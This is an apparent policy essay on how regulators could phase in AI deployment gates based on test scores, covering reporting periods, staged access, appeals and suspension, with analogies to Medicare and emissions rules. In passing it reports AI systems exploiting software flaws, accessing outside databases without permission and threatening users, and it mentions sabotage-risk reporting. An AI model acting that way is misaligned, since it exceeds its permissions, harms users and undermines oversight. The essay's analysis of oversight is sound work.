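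A ban stops a harmful release directly, while a fine works only if the threat of it deters the developer. A developer that expects to earn billions from a model may pay the fine and release it anyway. If fines deterred only a tenth of the harmful releases that the ban would stop, d would fall from 50 to 5 per cent in the attack example. Waiting would then allow $10 million of harm a month and, if a wrongful fine cost as much as a wrongful ban, avoid $20 million of wrongful penalties.

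A delayed fine also keeps some of its deterrent effect. If fines begin next January for any model still on sale, a developer has a reason to fix its model this year. A delayed ban, however, does nothing about copies people have already downloaded. Because a fine punishes a company for what it did, it also requires better proof than a precaution such as quarantine, which health officials can impose on suspicion.

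A court can order a refund of a wrongful fine, but a developer whose deployment was wrongly limited can't get back the months in which a rival took its customers. This weakens the argument for delaying fines, particularly small ones. Even so, if a rule includes both fines and deployment limits, its writers could reasonably have the limits take effect first.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula is least reliable for the harms that make delay most worrying. If a regulator wrongly lets a developer publish a model's weights, the harm continues long after T has run out, so H has to include everything that anyone later does with the weights. A regulator that blocks a model can lift the block next month if it was a mistake, and the formula leaves out the value of keeping that option. A block isn't always reversible, though, because a small company may not survive six months without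 a product.

Comparing expected values also means treating a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Most governments would pay more than $10 billion to avoid the gamble, because a country can recover from a loss of that size.

Nobody knows r for rare catastrophes. With the other figures unchanged, and leaving aside later accuracy, the two sides balance when r is 0.004, or one harmful release in about 21 years. Everything that has happened so far is consistent with a rate above or below that. A regulator should act now if it believes the rate is higher, and wait if it believes the rate is lower.

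H may not stay constant either. If harm doubled every four months, like the length of tasks that models can complete, the year's delay would allow about $3.7 billion in harm instead of $1.2 billion. There is no good reason to think harm follows task length that closely, but an estimate that assumes no growth is probably too low.

On the other hand, d may be too high, because blocking Larch prevents little harm if a criminal can use an equally capable rival instead. A law that covers every developer reduces this problem, but criminals could still use models from abroad and weights already in circulation.

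### The argument over evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, since the law makes developers disclose evidence about risks and lets public bodies check it. It also notes that some risks are no longer hypothetical, because models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

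People who want strong evidence before strong rules have a reasonable case. Governor Newsom made it when he vetoed SB 1047 and asked for rules based on science. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from very advanced AI aren't meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate them. A regulator allowed to act on such estimates can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

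In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise firms against writing down dangers, since the documents may turn up in a lawsuit. Some failures also give little warning in the record, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after completing nine missions.

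Casper and his co-authors also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies asked for more research for years after governments had good reason to act. The paper sets testimony on tobacco from 1965 and a climate paper from 1990 beside a 2024 letter against California's AI bill, and the three are hard to tell apart. This is a good warning about motives, but the historical examples all come from disputes in which the doubters turned out to be wrong. People have also asked for more evidence about dangers that never appeared, and those cases get less attention.

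A better reason for acting early is that a year without incidents provides very little evidence about how often rare harms occur. At the invented rate of 0.02 harmful releases a month, there is a 79 per cent chance of a year without one. At 0.004, the rate at which the two sides balance, the chance is 95 per cent. A regulator that waited a year and saw nothing go wrong would therefore have learned little about which rate was right. If the harm is common and modest, however, a year of records can be enough to settle the question.

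The two camps disagree less about reporting periods than this suggests. Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (as a ban limits food ingredients), from process rules, which limit how they go about it (as with nutrition labels). They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

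A score-based gate is a substantive rule, while a duty to run the test and publish the result is a process rule. On this argument, reporting should start at once, but when the gate takes effect is open to debate. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of process rules small compared with the risks. That is mostly fair for paperwork, although Medicare's antibiotic measure shows that publishing a score can change behaviour for the worse even without a penalty.

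The warning about delay applies more strongly at the end of the reporting period, when someone will ask for another year. A request for more evidence is very hard to satisfy if it doesn't specify what evidence is needed, so the regulator can guard against this delay by naming in advance the studies it needs, the deadline for them, and what happens if they are late or inconclusive.

### Safeguards before the verdict on Claude Opus 4

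In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before its tests had established whether the model needed them. Its policy required ASL-3 unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold for it, so an unclear result meant using the stricter protections. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

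The protections were narrow. Classifiers checked what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They weren't meant to stop someone from looking up the formula for sarin. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. The weights are large files, so a thief would have to move them slowly or be noticed.

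Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions and would add moderately to computing costs. In the formula, f stayed above zero but C was tiny, because a wrongly blocked biologist lost an answer rather than access to the whole model. The company could also act quickly because it had started early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the work began when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet require the protections.

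Fourteen months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still committed the company to maintaining or improving these protections for models that cross the threshold. Provisional safeguards can easily become permanent, which is a good reason to prefer inexpensive ones.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

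The policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known kinds of weapon, and a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers new kinds that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but it introduced protections for both thresholds.

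Thresholds like CB-2 make "not crossed" the easier verdict to defend, even when everyone involved is honest. To show that a model has crossed the threshold, evaluators need evidence about every step from design to release of a weapon, and they can't ethically try the whole sequence. To conclude that it hasn't, they need only point to one step where the model seems weak. Anthropic had also reworded the CB-2 threshold two weeks before the June verdict. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the aim was to match the danger better. Nothing suggests that the new wording decided the result, but a regulator that changed a threshold so soon before applying it would need to publish the result under both versions.

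Intermediate warning levels would make such decisions depend less on one distant threshold. Evaluators can measure how long a novice takes to complete one laboratory step with a model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's plan. A rule could require a modest safeguard when either measurement reaches a warning level, so that some protection is in place while the evidence is still partial. In its July policy, Anthropic similarly raises the possibility of earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, for AI that automates research.

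Anthropic had already done something like this in practice. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the duty to report no longer depended on the threshold.

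### A pledge to pause, and a pause

Anthropic's earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), attached a much heavier consequence to its thresholds. It publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment, mainly because a company that stopped alone might leave the lead to developers with weaker protections. Anthropic also cited ambiguous thresholds, slow government action, and security standards that no company can yet meet by itself.

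Williams and Freund assess the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They point out that an escape clause in a footnote to the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They also say the company had a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause.

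They first reacted rather negatively because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later saw it more favourably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause and preferred honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. The new policy adds regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals, but Anthropic still largely grades itself.

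Nine months later Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

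A pause therefore didn't require the pledge, and the pledge didn't last until one happened. The February change is the more useful lesson for a legal gate. If the only consequence is a complete stop, whoever decides will be tempted to find that the evidence isn't strong enough. A law that binds all competitors can remove the fear of losing to them, but it doesn't remove this temptation, because developers will still supply much of the evidence.

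### OpenAI's precautionary levels

OpenAI has acted on hacking risks before they were proven. Its policy has two upper levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work that used the model without meeting stronger controls.

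Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. If it had waited for that conclusion, the work would have continued under the weaker controls for most of August. It began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The version for general customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

One confirmed suspicion doesn't show how often such precautions are justified, and OpenAI made both the provisional judgment and the final one. Still, OpenAI, like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, acted before it was sure and took measures far milder than a permanent ban. The two cases support temporary protections during a reporting period more strongly than they support full enforcement of an untried cut-off.

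### Interim safeguards

An interim safeguard is a protection that applies while a gate isn't yet binding. Staged access is probably the most useful. The developer first hosts the model on its own computers for vetted customers, with monitoring, and widens access as evidence comes in. The developer can withdraw a hosted model if something goes wrong but can't recall published weights, so the regulator should at least forbid developers to publish the weights of a model that scores above the provisional cut-off.

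In the attack example, suppose staged access prevents 80 per cent of the harm a full block would prevent, and costs a wrongly restricted developer $10 million instead of $50 million. The table compares the monthly cost of three policies, counting both the remaining preventable harm and the wrongful restrictions.

| Harmful releases | Report only | Staged access | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 500 months | $10 million | $6 million | $20 million |
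| One in 50 months | $100 million | $24 million | $20 million |
| One in 5 months | $1 billion | $204 million | $20 million |

Staged access is the cheapest policy if harmful releases are very rare and almost the cheapest if they occur about every four years. If they occur every five months, the regulator should block, but people would probably have noticed disasters on that scale already. Reporting alone is never the cheapest of the three. These results depend on the invented costs, and a full block would look much worse if each wrongful block cost $500 million.

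A provisional cut-off with a wide margin lets the regulator save its harshest response for scores that measurement error can't easily explain. An untried test needs a wider margin than an ordinary guard band because nobody has yet measured most of its errors. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends setting the level that triggers only a report substantially below the level that triggers a pause. She would set the reporting level very conservatively while the science of evaluation is immature. Her proposal is for a hypothetical government project to build highly advanced AI, but it would suit a regulator too.

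For Larch's rule, with a final cut-off of 120 tasks out of 200, the interim levels might look like this.

| Tasks completed | What applies during the reporting period |
|---|---|
| Under 90 | The developer publishes the score |
| 90 to 119 | It also sends the full logs to the regulator before release |
| 120 to 149 | Vetted customers only, on the developer's computers, with monitoring |
| 150 or more | No release outside the company until outside experts have examined the model |

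Larch, which scored 123, would go on sale to vetted customers while the regulator examined the test. The strictest restrictions apply at 150, about four standard errors above the cut-off of 120, so a model whose true score was 120 would hardly ever face them by chance. It could still face them because the tasks were a poor guide to real attacks, so a score of 150 leads to an outside examination instead of an automatic ban.

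Even these levels will miss some dangers, so the regulator also needs an emergency power to suspend a model whatever its score. To prevent arbitrary bans, the law could require the regulator to publish its reasons, limit each suspension to 30 days unless a court extends it, and allow suspensions only on specified evidence, such as a confirmed attack. The power is of little use if warnings arrive late. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence reports, set up in 1959, which cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour within a year. Any official could write such a report. Engineers would need a similar channel for reporting dangerous abilities, including outside working hours.

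### The rush before the deadline

A known start date gives developers a reason to release early. American truck buyers had a similar reason to buy early before stricter emission standards for new engines took effect in 2007. The new engines cost more and their reliability was uncertain, while trucks with older engines could stay on the road. Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins found in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (2018) that sales rose in the months before the deadline and slumped afterwards. Much of the rise came from buyers moving purchases forward, but the trucks they bought early could go on polluting for years.

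AI developers might rush to beat a new standard less than the truck industry does, or more. An exemption for an old model is worth less, because a leading AI model may lose most of its customers to a successor within a year, whereas a truck can work for well over a decade. But rushing is easier for AI developers, who can release a finished model in a day, while truck makers have limited factory capacity. A model released six weeks early may also have missed six weeks of safety testing, whereas a truck bought early is the same as one bought later under the old standard.

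The incentive to rush a release depends largely on how the law treats existing models. If it exempts every model released before enforcement begins, a developer can avoid the gate by releasing earlier, and published weights remain useful to attackers however old they are. The EU instead gave developers two extra years to bring older general-purpose models into compliance, so they have less to gain from rushing. A shorter extension would reduce that gain further.

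The law could also limit the exemption to models released before legislators proposed the rule, when nobody could have been racing to avoid it. Any other model still on sale when enforcement began would have to pass. This would be harder on customers who had built products around an existing model, so they might need a few months to switch. Interim safeguards also help, because a developer gains little by releasing Larch a month before the deadline if a score of 123 already limits it to vetted customers.

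## Moving from reporting to enforcement

Interim safeguards can protect people while a regulator tries out a test, but the regulator eventually has to enforce the rule or drop it. The simplest way to end a reporting period is on a fixed date. European car makers knew that the road limit would apply from 1 September 2017, without anyone having to make a further decision. Medicare's year of publication is similar, since the published data don't have to show that a measure works.

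If a law sets a fixed date for enforcement, enforcement begins then even if the test is faulty. A ban based on FrontierMath scores that took effect in May 2026, for example, would have begun just as the test's faults came to light. Legislators can move the date, as the EU did when the standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, but they may have to pass a new law to do so.

A rule can instead begin when the evidence meets stated conditions. This avoids enforcing a test nobody has checked, but the conditions may never be met to everyone's satisfaction. A developer facing a ban has good reason to dispute every study, and can often do so honestly, because there will always be a newer model the study didn't cover. Each added condition also makes a delay more likely. If a regulator has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of four unrelated conditions within six months, it has only a 41 per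 cent chance of meeting them all.

Even a mild request for more evidence can leave a rule without a date. In a letter to Medicare, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2022) asked that a new measure of how hospitals screen patients for social needs stay voluntary for now, and that Medicare assess the first year of reporting before revisiting the date for making it mandatory. This was reasonable for an untried measure, but it did not commit anyone to a decision.

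The third option is a fixed date that someone has limited power to postpone. It handles a broken test better than a date alone, but whoever holds the power will face lobbying. If a ban would cost a developer $100 million a month, a three-month postponement is worth $300 million, so even a small chance of getting one justifies spending heavily on lawyers and commissioned studies. The people the rule protects each have much less at stake and may not know that a postponement is being considered.

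The law can make lobbying less rewarding by allowing only one postponement, of at most three months, and only if the test has failed a condition specified in the law. Interim restrictions should continue during the postponement. Larch's developer would then gain three more months of sales to vetted customers, which is worth much less to it than three months of general release.

### If nobody decides

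A regulator may miss its deadline because it is short of staff, divided or afraid of a lawsuit, so the law has to specify whether enforcement begins anyway. In the last section's invented examples, a month's delay had a net cost of $80 million for the rule on major attacks, but a net benefit of $1.4 million for the rule on consumer advice. Enforcement of the attack rule should therefore begin by default, while enforcement of the consumer advice rule could wait until the regulator approves it. To prevent an indefinite wait, the law could make the consumer advice rule lapse after a year unless the regulator confirms it, so that legislators notice the delay.

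Where enforcement is the default, a named body should be able to stop it by publishing its reasons. If the body publishes nothing, the rule takes effect. A small panel of measurement specialists with no financial ties to developers would be better for this role than the regulator that chose the test, which would have to admit its own mistake, provided the panel can read the full test logs. Its published reasons should identify the failed condition, the repair needed and the new enforcement date.

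An underfunded panel could let a broken test through by doing nothing. In its first three months, Larch's rule could limit the damage by blocking outright only models that completed 150 or more tasks and leaving the rest under the interim levels.

### Conditions to check before a score counts

The first condition should be that independent laboratories get the same results. To check this for Larch's test, two laboratories could test the same ten models using the same written instructions. Suppose that one model's scores in repeated runs at one laboratory have a standard deviation of 4 tasks. If the laboratories differed only by chance, then 95 per cent of the time their scores on any one model would be within about 11 tasks of each other, and their average difference across ten models would be within about 3.5 tasks. A larger average difference would suggest that they are running the test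 differently.

The regulator shouldn't also require the two laboratories' scores to agree within 11 tasks on every model. With ten models, two laboratories that worked identically would fail that requirement about 40 per cent of the time. Close agreement also doesn't prove that the instructions are good, because both laboratories could be using the same clumsy harness.

The second condition is that the regulator knows how large the test's error is at the cut-off. It should publish a margin of error that covers chance, grading mistakes and differences between harnesses, and count how many models on the register score within that margin. If 25 of 40 models do, the regulator can't use the test to decide most cases. The law could allow enforcement only when no more than one model in five falls within the margin.

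A third condition is a demonstrated link between the score and the property that worries legislators. To test for this link, outside experts could recruit people with little hacking skill and have them attack a realistic practice network with help from eight models, four that scored above 120 and four that scored below. If the scores were unrelated to how much the models helped, the four high scorers would have only a 1 in 70 chance of ranking as the four most helpful.

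A mathematics test might pass this check too, because newer models tend to be better at most things. So the regulator should include models whose hacking skill doesn't match their general ability, such as a small model trained for intrusion and a large one trained without hacking material. Even a clear result would show only that models with higher scores tend to give more help, and would not establish how much help is too much.

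Finally, the test needs some room for scores to rise before it saturates. Medicare calls a measure with no room left "topped out" and defines the term numerically. Under the US federal regulation *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts* (eCFR), a measure is topped out if hospitals at the 75th and 90th percentiles have statistically indistinguishable scores and the truncated coefficient of variation is 0.10 or less. That coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, after leaving out the most extreme scores.

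Medicare's definition suits a programme that ranks hospitals, but it could retire a pass-or-fail test too early. Such a test needs room for higher scores mainly so that the regulator can raise the cut-off. If the best score rises from 150 in January to 165 in April and continues at the same rate, it will reach 195 in October. If the first review is due the following January, the regulator should have harder tasks ready well before then.

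Only two of these conditions should be able to block enforcement, because a score can't support a penalty if laboratories disagree on it or its error is unknown. A weak link between the score and real harm is a reason to keep staged access but postpone fines, since a fine needs stronger proof than a precaution. A lack of headroom in the test can be addressed in the next version. Limiting the blocking conditions to two raises the regulator's chance of meeting the requirements within six months from 41 to 64 per cent.

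### Who may change the cut-off

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out that SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, had no procedure for updating its thresholds except to adjust them for inflation. They expect any fixed threshold to go out of date, either by covering models that have turned out to be harmless or by missing dangerous ones. They mainly discuss thresholds based on training compute, but a cut-off score has the same problem.

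Arnold and Bernardo also explain why legislators leave updating out. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will expand its powers, and the agency may lack the expertise to choose a new cut-off. They recommend naming who makes the updates, giving that body access to experts, and holding reviews at predictable times with notice and a chance to comment. They also recommend a purpose clause in the law that limits what an update can do. For Larch's rule, the clause might allow the regulator to move the cut-off only to keep it at the point where a model substantially helps unskilled people break into company networks, so the regulator couldn't use the rule against chatbots that produce offensive text.

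*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises policymakers to provide for revising or replacing the metric as well as the cut-off. If the answers to Larch's test leak, changing the cut-off won't make the scores trustworthy. The law should also state which changes the regulator can make alone. The European Commission's factors for car emissions failed in court only on procedural grounds.

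Medicare has different rules for large and small changes to how it scores hospitals. For most measures, it must calculate its performance standards, the levels that earn hospitals points, at least 60 days before the performance period begins. After that, it may correct the standards once for an error that would significantly change them, and it may make minor technical updates. Substantive changes to a measure require formal rulemaking with public notice.

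A 60-day rule would have stopped Anthropic from rewording its CB-2 threshold two weeks before judging a model against it. But technical changes are harder to tell from substantive ones in AI testing. A new line in the model's instructions looks technical but may move scores by more than 20 points. The regulator could run ten reference models on the test before and after each change, and treat the change as substantive if their average score moves by more than chance can explain.

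### How long an old version stays acceptable

When a regulator issues a new version of a test, some developers will be halfway through the old one. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage addressed a similar problem with the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he proposed updating the code every quarter and letting companies follow a version up to one quarter old. He thought slower updates would leave the code far behind the technology, and faster updates or no grace period would make it hard for companies to plan.

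Under this schedule, a version issued on 1 January would be replaced on 1 April but remain acceptable until 1 July. The length of task that leading models can complete may nearly triple in those six months. That lag is tolerable for a rule about paperwork but close to the limit for a test of dangerous abilities, so the old version of such a test should expire immediately if its answers leak or someone finds a serious fault.

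A developer could also take both versions and submit the better result. The rule could prevent this by requiring each developer to register for one version before testing and by counting only the result from that version. The regulator would still have to check that the two versions are equally hard, or developers would all register for the easier one.

Writing 200 sound tasks every quarter may be unrealistic, given how many faults turned up in SWE-bench Pro. A regulator could instead replace 50 tasks each quarter. Each version would then keep 150 tasks from the previous one, which would help the regulator translate scores between versions. Each task would stay in use for at most fifteen months, including the overlap.

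Brundage wanted the EU to update the code and the trigger for its strictest duties together, because neither makes sense without the other. He also wanted the AI Office to say early which changes it was considering. Because rules tend to grow, he suggested simplifying them by default, for example by making officials justify some of them again every year. The same approach could apply to a test's instructions, which may otherwise gain a new exception every quarter.

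### Suspending a test

Medicare neither rewarded nor penalised hospitals under its Value-Based Purchasing programme in the 2023 programme year, because the pandemic had affected the data. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, set this out in its official rule, *Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment Systems for Acute Care Hospitals* (2022). It gave no hospital a total score and returned exactly the 2 per cent of basic payments that it had held back, so a hospital with $50 million in such payments got back the $1 million withheld.

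The programme had in effect gone back to a reporting period. CMS kept publishing results on all the measures, including those it had suspended, so patients and researchers could still see how hospitals were doing.

CMS had done the same for 2022. In *FY 2022 Hospital VBP Program* (2021), it explained that a hospital could give care that met clinical standards and still score worse because of the pandemic. CMS had already warned in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs, Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments* (2020) that it might propose not to score hospitals if it lacked enough data to compare them reliably. Hospitals therefore knew of a possible reason for suspension well before CMS used it.

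The American Hospital Association supported the suspension for 2023. The Leapfrog Group, which campaigns for hospital safety, objected and accused CMS of departing from its own policy on when to suspend measures. It also opposed suspending a separate programme that cuts payments to hospitals with high rates of hospital-acquired infections and other harms. CMS estimated that this second suspension would cost Medicare over $350 million. Leapfrog wanted some penalty to remain for hospitals that were "catastrophically dangerous to patients", especially during a public health emergency.

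Both sides had a point. CMS couldn't separate the effects of the virus from those of poor care, but the very worst hospitals may well have been bad in any year. CMS could perhaps have penalised only hospitals with extremely poor results. Similarly, if a fault made Larch's scores uncertain by only a few tasks, an AI regulator could suspend the cut-off of 120 but still restrict models that completed 150 or more.

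A suspension can also affect later scores. The California Hospital Association's *VBP Impact Analysis* explains that CMS left data from January to June 2020 out of its calculations for the 2024 and 2025 programme years. A regulator that suspends an AI test would have to remove the faulty results from any baseline and any calculation that links test versions, or they would distort the next cut-off score.

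Hospitals stay open whether or not CMS adjusts their Medicare payments, but suspending a deployment limit would allow a blocked model to go on sale. If the suspension lifted every restriction, developers would benefit from finding faults in the test and reporting them on the day of a release, but if it froze every release, the regulator could delay fixing the test.

If a test's scores turn out to be worthless, interim levels based on that test won't work either, so the law should name in advance a backup that doesn't use them. For Larch's rule, the backup could limit any new model above a set amount of training compute to vetted customers until the regulator repairs the test. This would restrict some harmless models, so it should expire after three months. Models already on sale could stay on sale unless the fault had made them look safer than they were. Models that the faulty test had blocked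 should be retested first.

### Retiring a test

Under Medicare's rules, a measure stays in the programme until CMS removes or replaces it through rulemaking. The eight grounds for removal include being topped out, conflicting with current clinical practice, failing to improve patient outcomes and having costs that outweigh its benefits. CMS decides case by case, so it can keep a measure that meets one of these grounds.

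CMS can remove a measure immediately if collecting the data raises specific concerns about patients' safety, but it must publish those concerns. A measure like the four-hour target for antibiotics might justify this power. An AI regulator might need the same power if a refusal test led developers to train models that wouldn't tell parents what to do when a child had swallowed bleach.

Most of Medicare's grounds for retiring a measure would also suit a test that gates AI deployment, with leaked answers added. But a regulator can't spend a year on rulemaking when a test may saturate in three months. It could suspend the test, publish its reasons and complete the formal retirement later. The law should also set a date by which the regulator must adopt a replacement or ask legislators to end the gate.

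### Who runs the test and who pays

Developers know their models best and can test them cheaply, but they have a stake in the result. Medicare lets hospitals report much of their own data but checks a sample. In one programme, according to the eCFR, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, picks 450 hospitals at random and another 50 for reasons such as an unusual result or a failed check the year before. Each hospital has 30 days to send in patients' records and needs a reliability score of at least 75 per cent.

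Sampling makes sense with thousands of hospitals, but if only a few dozen AI models a year are capable enough to need the test, a regulator can have an outside laboratory test them all. Developers could still run the test themselves first to avoid surprises.

A testing laboratory hired by a developer has a reason to keep its customer happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. One option would be for the regulator to collect a fee for each model, pool the money and assign laboratories at random. If, for illustration, 40 models a year were tested at $500,000 each, the fund would need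 $20 million a year. Fees could rise with a developer's revenue so that small companies paid less than OpenAI.

Someone also has to check the laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. For a score-based gate, this body could occasionally send the same model to two laboratories without telling either, and compare the results.

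For each model, the public register should list the exact version and settings, the score and its margin of error, every official attempt, the laboratory's name and the decision. The regulator should keep the full logs and the result on each task private, partly because they could show criminals which attacks worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests summaries or redacted versions for the public, with full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. It also suggests that findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if Larch passes without internet access, that pass should end on the day its developer gives it a browser.

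### Appeals without an automatic delay

If an appeal automatically suspends a restriction, developers have a financial reason to appeal even when their case is hopeless. A model that would earn $100 million a month on general release would earn $600 million during a six-month appeal.

Medicare gives hospitals 30 days to review their results and submit corrections before it publishes them. After that, a hospital has another 30 days to appeal on a short list of issues, such as whether Medicare calculated the hospital's points and weighted its scores correctly. It can't challenge the choice of measures, the performance standards or the scoring method. The regulation has no provision for suspending the payment adjustment during an appeal.

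Those limits are tolerable when a hospital has at most a few per cent of its payments at stake. They would be harsh for a developer that can't sell its main product, particularly if the test is invalid. An AI rule could handle complaints about a single result separately from complaints about the test itself. If a developer disputed a result over a problem such as a crashed harness or a grader's mistake, a second laboratory could retest the model within two weeks on new tasks. Both results would count unless the first was plainly faulty. Complaints about the test itself would go to the review panel, which could suspend the test for everyone.

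The restriction would stay in force during either process. A court could lift it early if the developer showed that the decision was probably wrong and that release under temporary safeguards would be safe enough. To limit the harm from a wrongful restriction, the panel should have to decide within perhaps 30 days, and a developer that wins should get its testing fees back.

Developers also need a way to get an exemption without proving anyone wrong. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that hasn't materially contributed to a risk after months of deployment, or that has fallen out of use. That would work better for common harms than for rare attacks, because a few months without an attack is little evidence that the model is safe.

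### An illustrative timetable

The table illustrates Larch's rule and doesn't describe any existing law. It assumes the regulator chooses a test and writes some spare tasks before the legislature adopts the rule.

| Month | Step | Decision | If the test fails at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rule takes effect with a provisional cut-off of 120, interim restrictions and public scores | Which laboratories and panel members to appoint | The backup rule applies until at least two laboratories are ready |
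| 1 | Engineers check all 200 tasks | Which tasks to keep | Replace faulty tasks with spares and check again in month 2 |
| 2 to 3 | Two laboratories test the same ten models | Whether their results agree | Rewrite the instructions and repeat once |
| 2 to 4 | Novices attack a practice network with help from eight models | Whether scores predict real help | Keep staged access but postpone fines |
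| 4 | The regulator publishes the margin of error and the final cut-off | Where to set the cut-off | Add tasks or widen the margin |
| 5 | The panel reports on the conditions | Whether to postpone | Postpone once, to month 9 at the latest |
| 6 | Enforcement begins unless the panel has postponed it | Pass, restrict or retest each model | Suspend the test and apply the backup rule |
| 9 | A new version replaces 50 tasks | Whether old and new scores match | Keep the old version for another quarter |
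| 12 | First review; the old version expires | Keep, change or retire the gate | Adopt a replacement by month 15 or let the gate lapse |

Six months would be too short for a danger like biological weapons, where a trial with novices takes much longer. It may be enough for hacking, because a practice network is quick to set up and the experimenters can see at once whether somebody has broken in.

Larch, with a score of 123 tasks, would remain available only to vetted customers until month 6. If the cut-off was still 120, its score would then be too close to the cut-off to decide, and it would be tested on a new set of tasks. If the combined result was also unclear, the rule's default would apply. For hacking ability, that default should be continued staged access.

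Suppose that in month 4 the engineers discover a serious fault they had missed, which makes 60 of the 200 tasks useless. The laboratories have kept full logs, so they can rescore all ten models on the other 140 tasks within days. The old cut-off was 60 per cent of the tasks, which would now be 84 out of 140, but that score may not represent the same ability as before because the faulty tasks could have been unusually hard or easy. The regulator would do better to set a new cut-off from the results on the practice network, which the fault didn't affect.

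The shorter test would have a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points near the cut-off, up from 3.5, so the margin would have to widen a little. If the remaining scores still predicted who got into the network, enforcement could begin in month 6 as planned. If they didn't, the panel would use its one postponement, the backup rule would apply for three months, and the regulator would have until month 9 to produce a working test. After that, the gate would lapse unless legislators voted to keep it.
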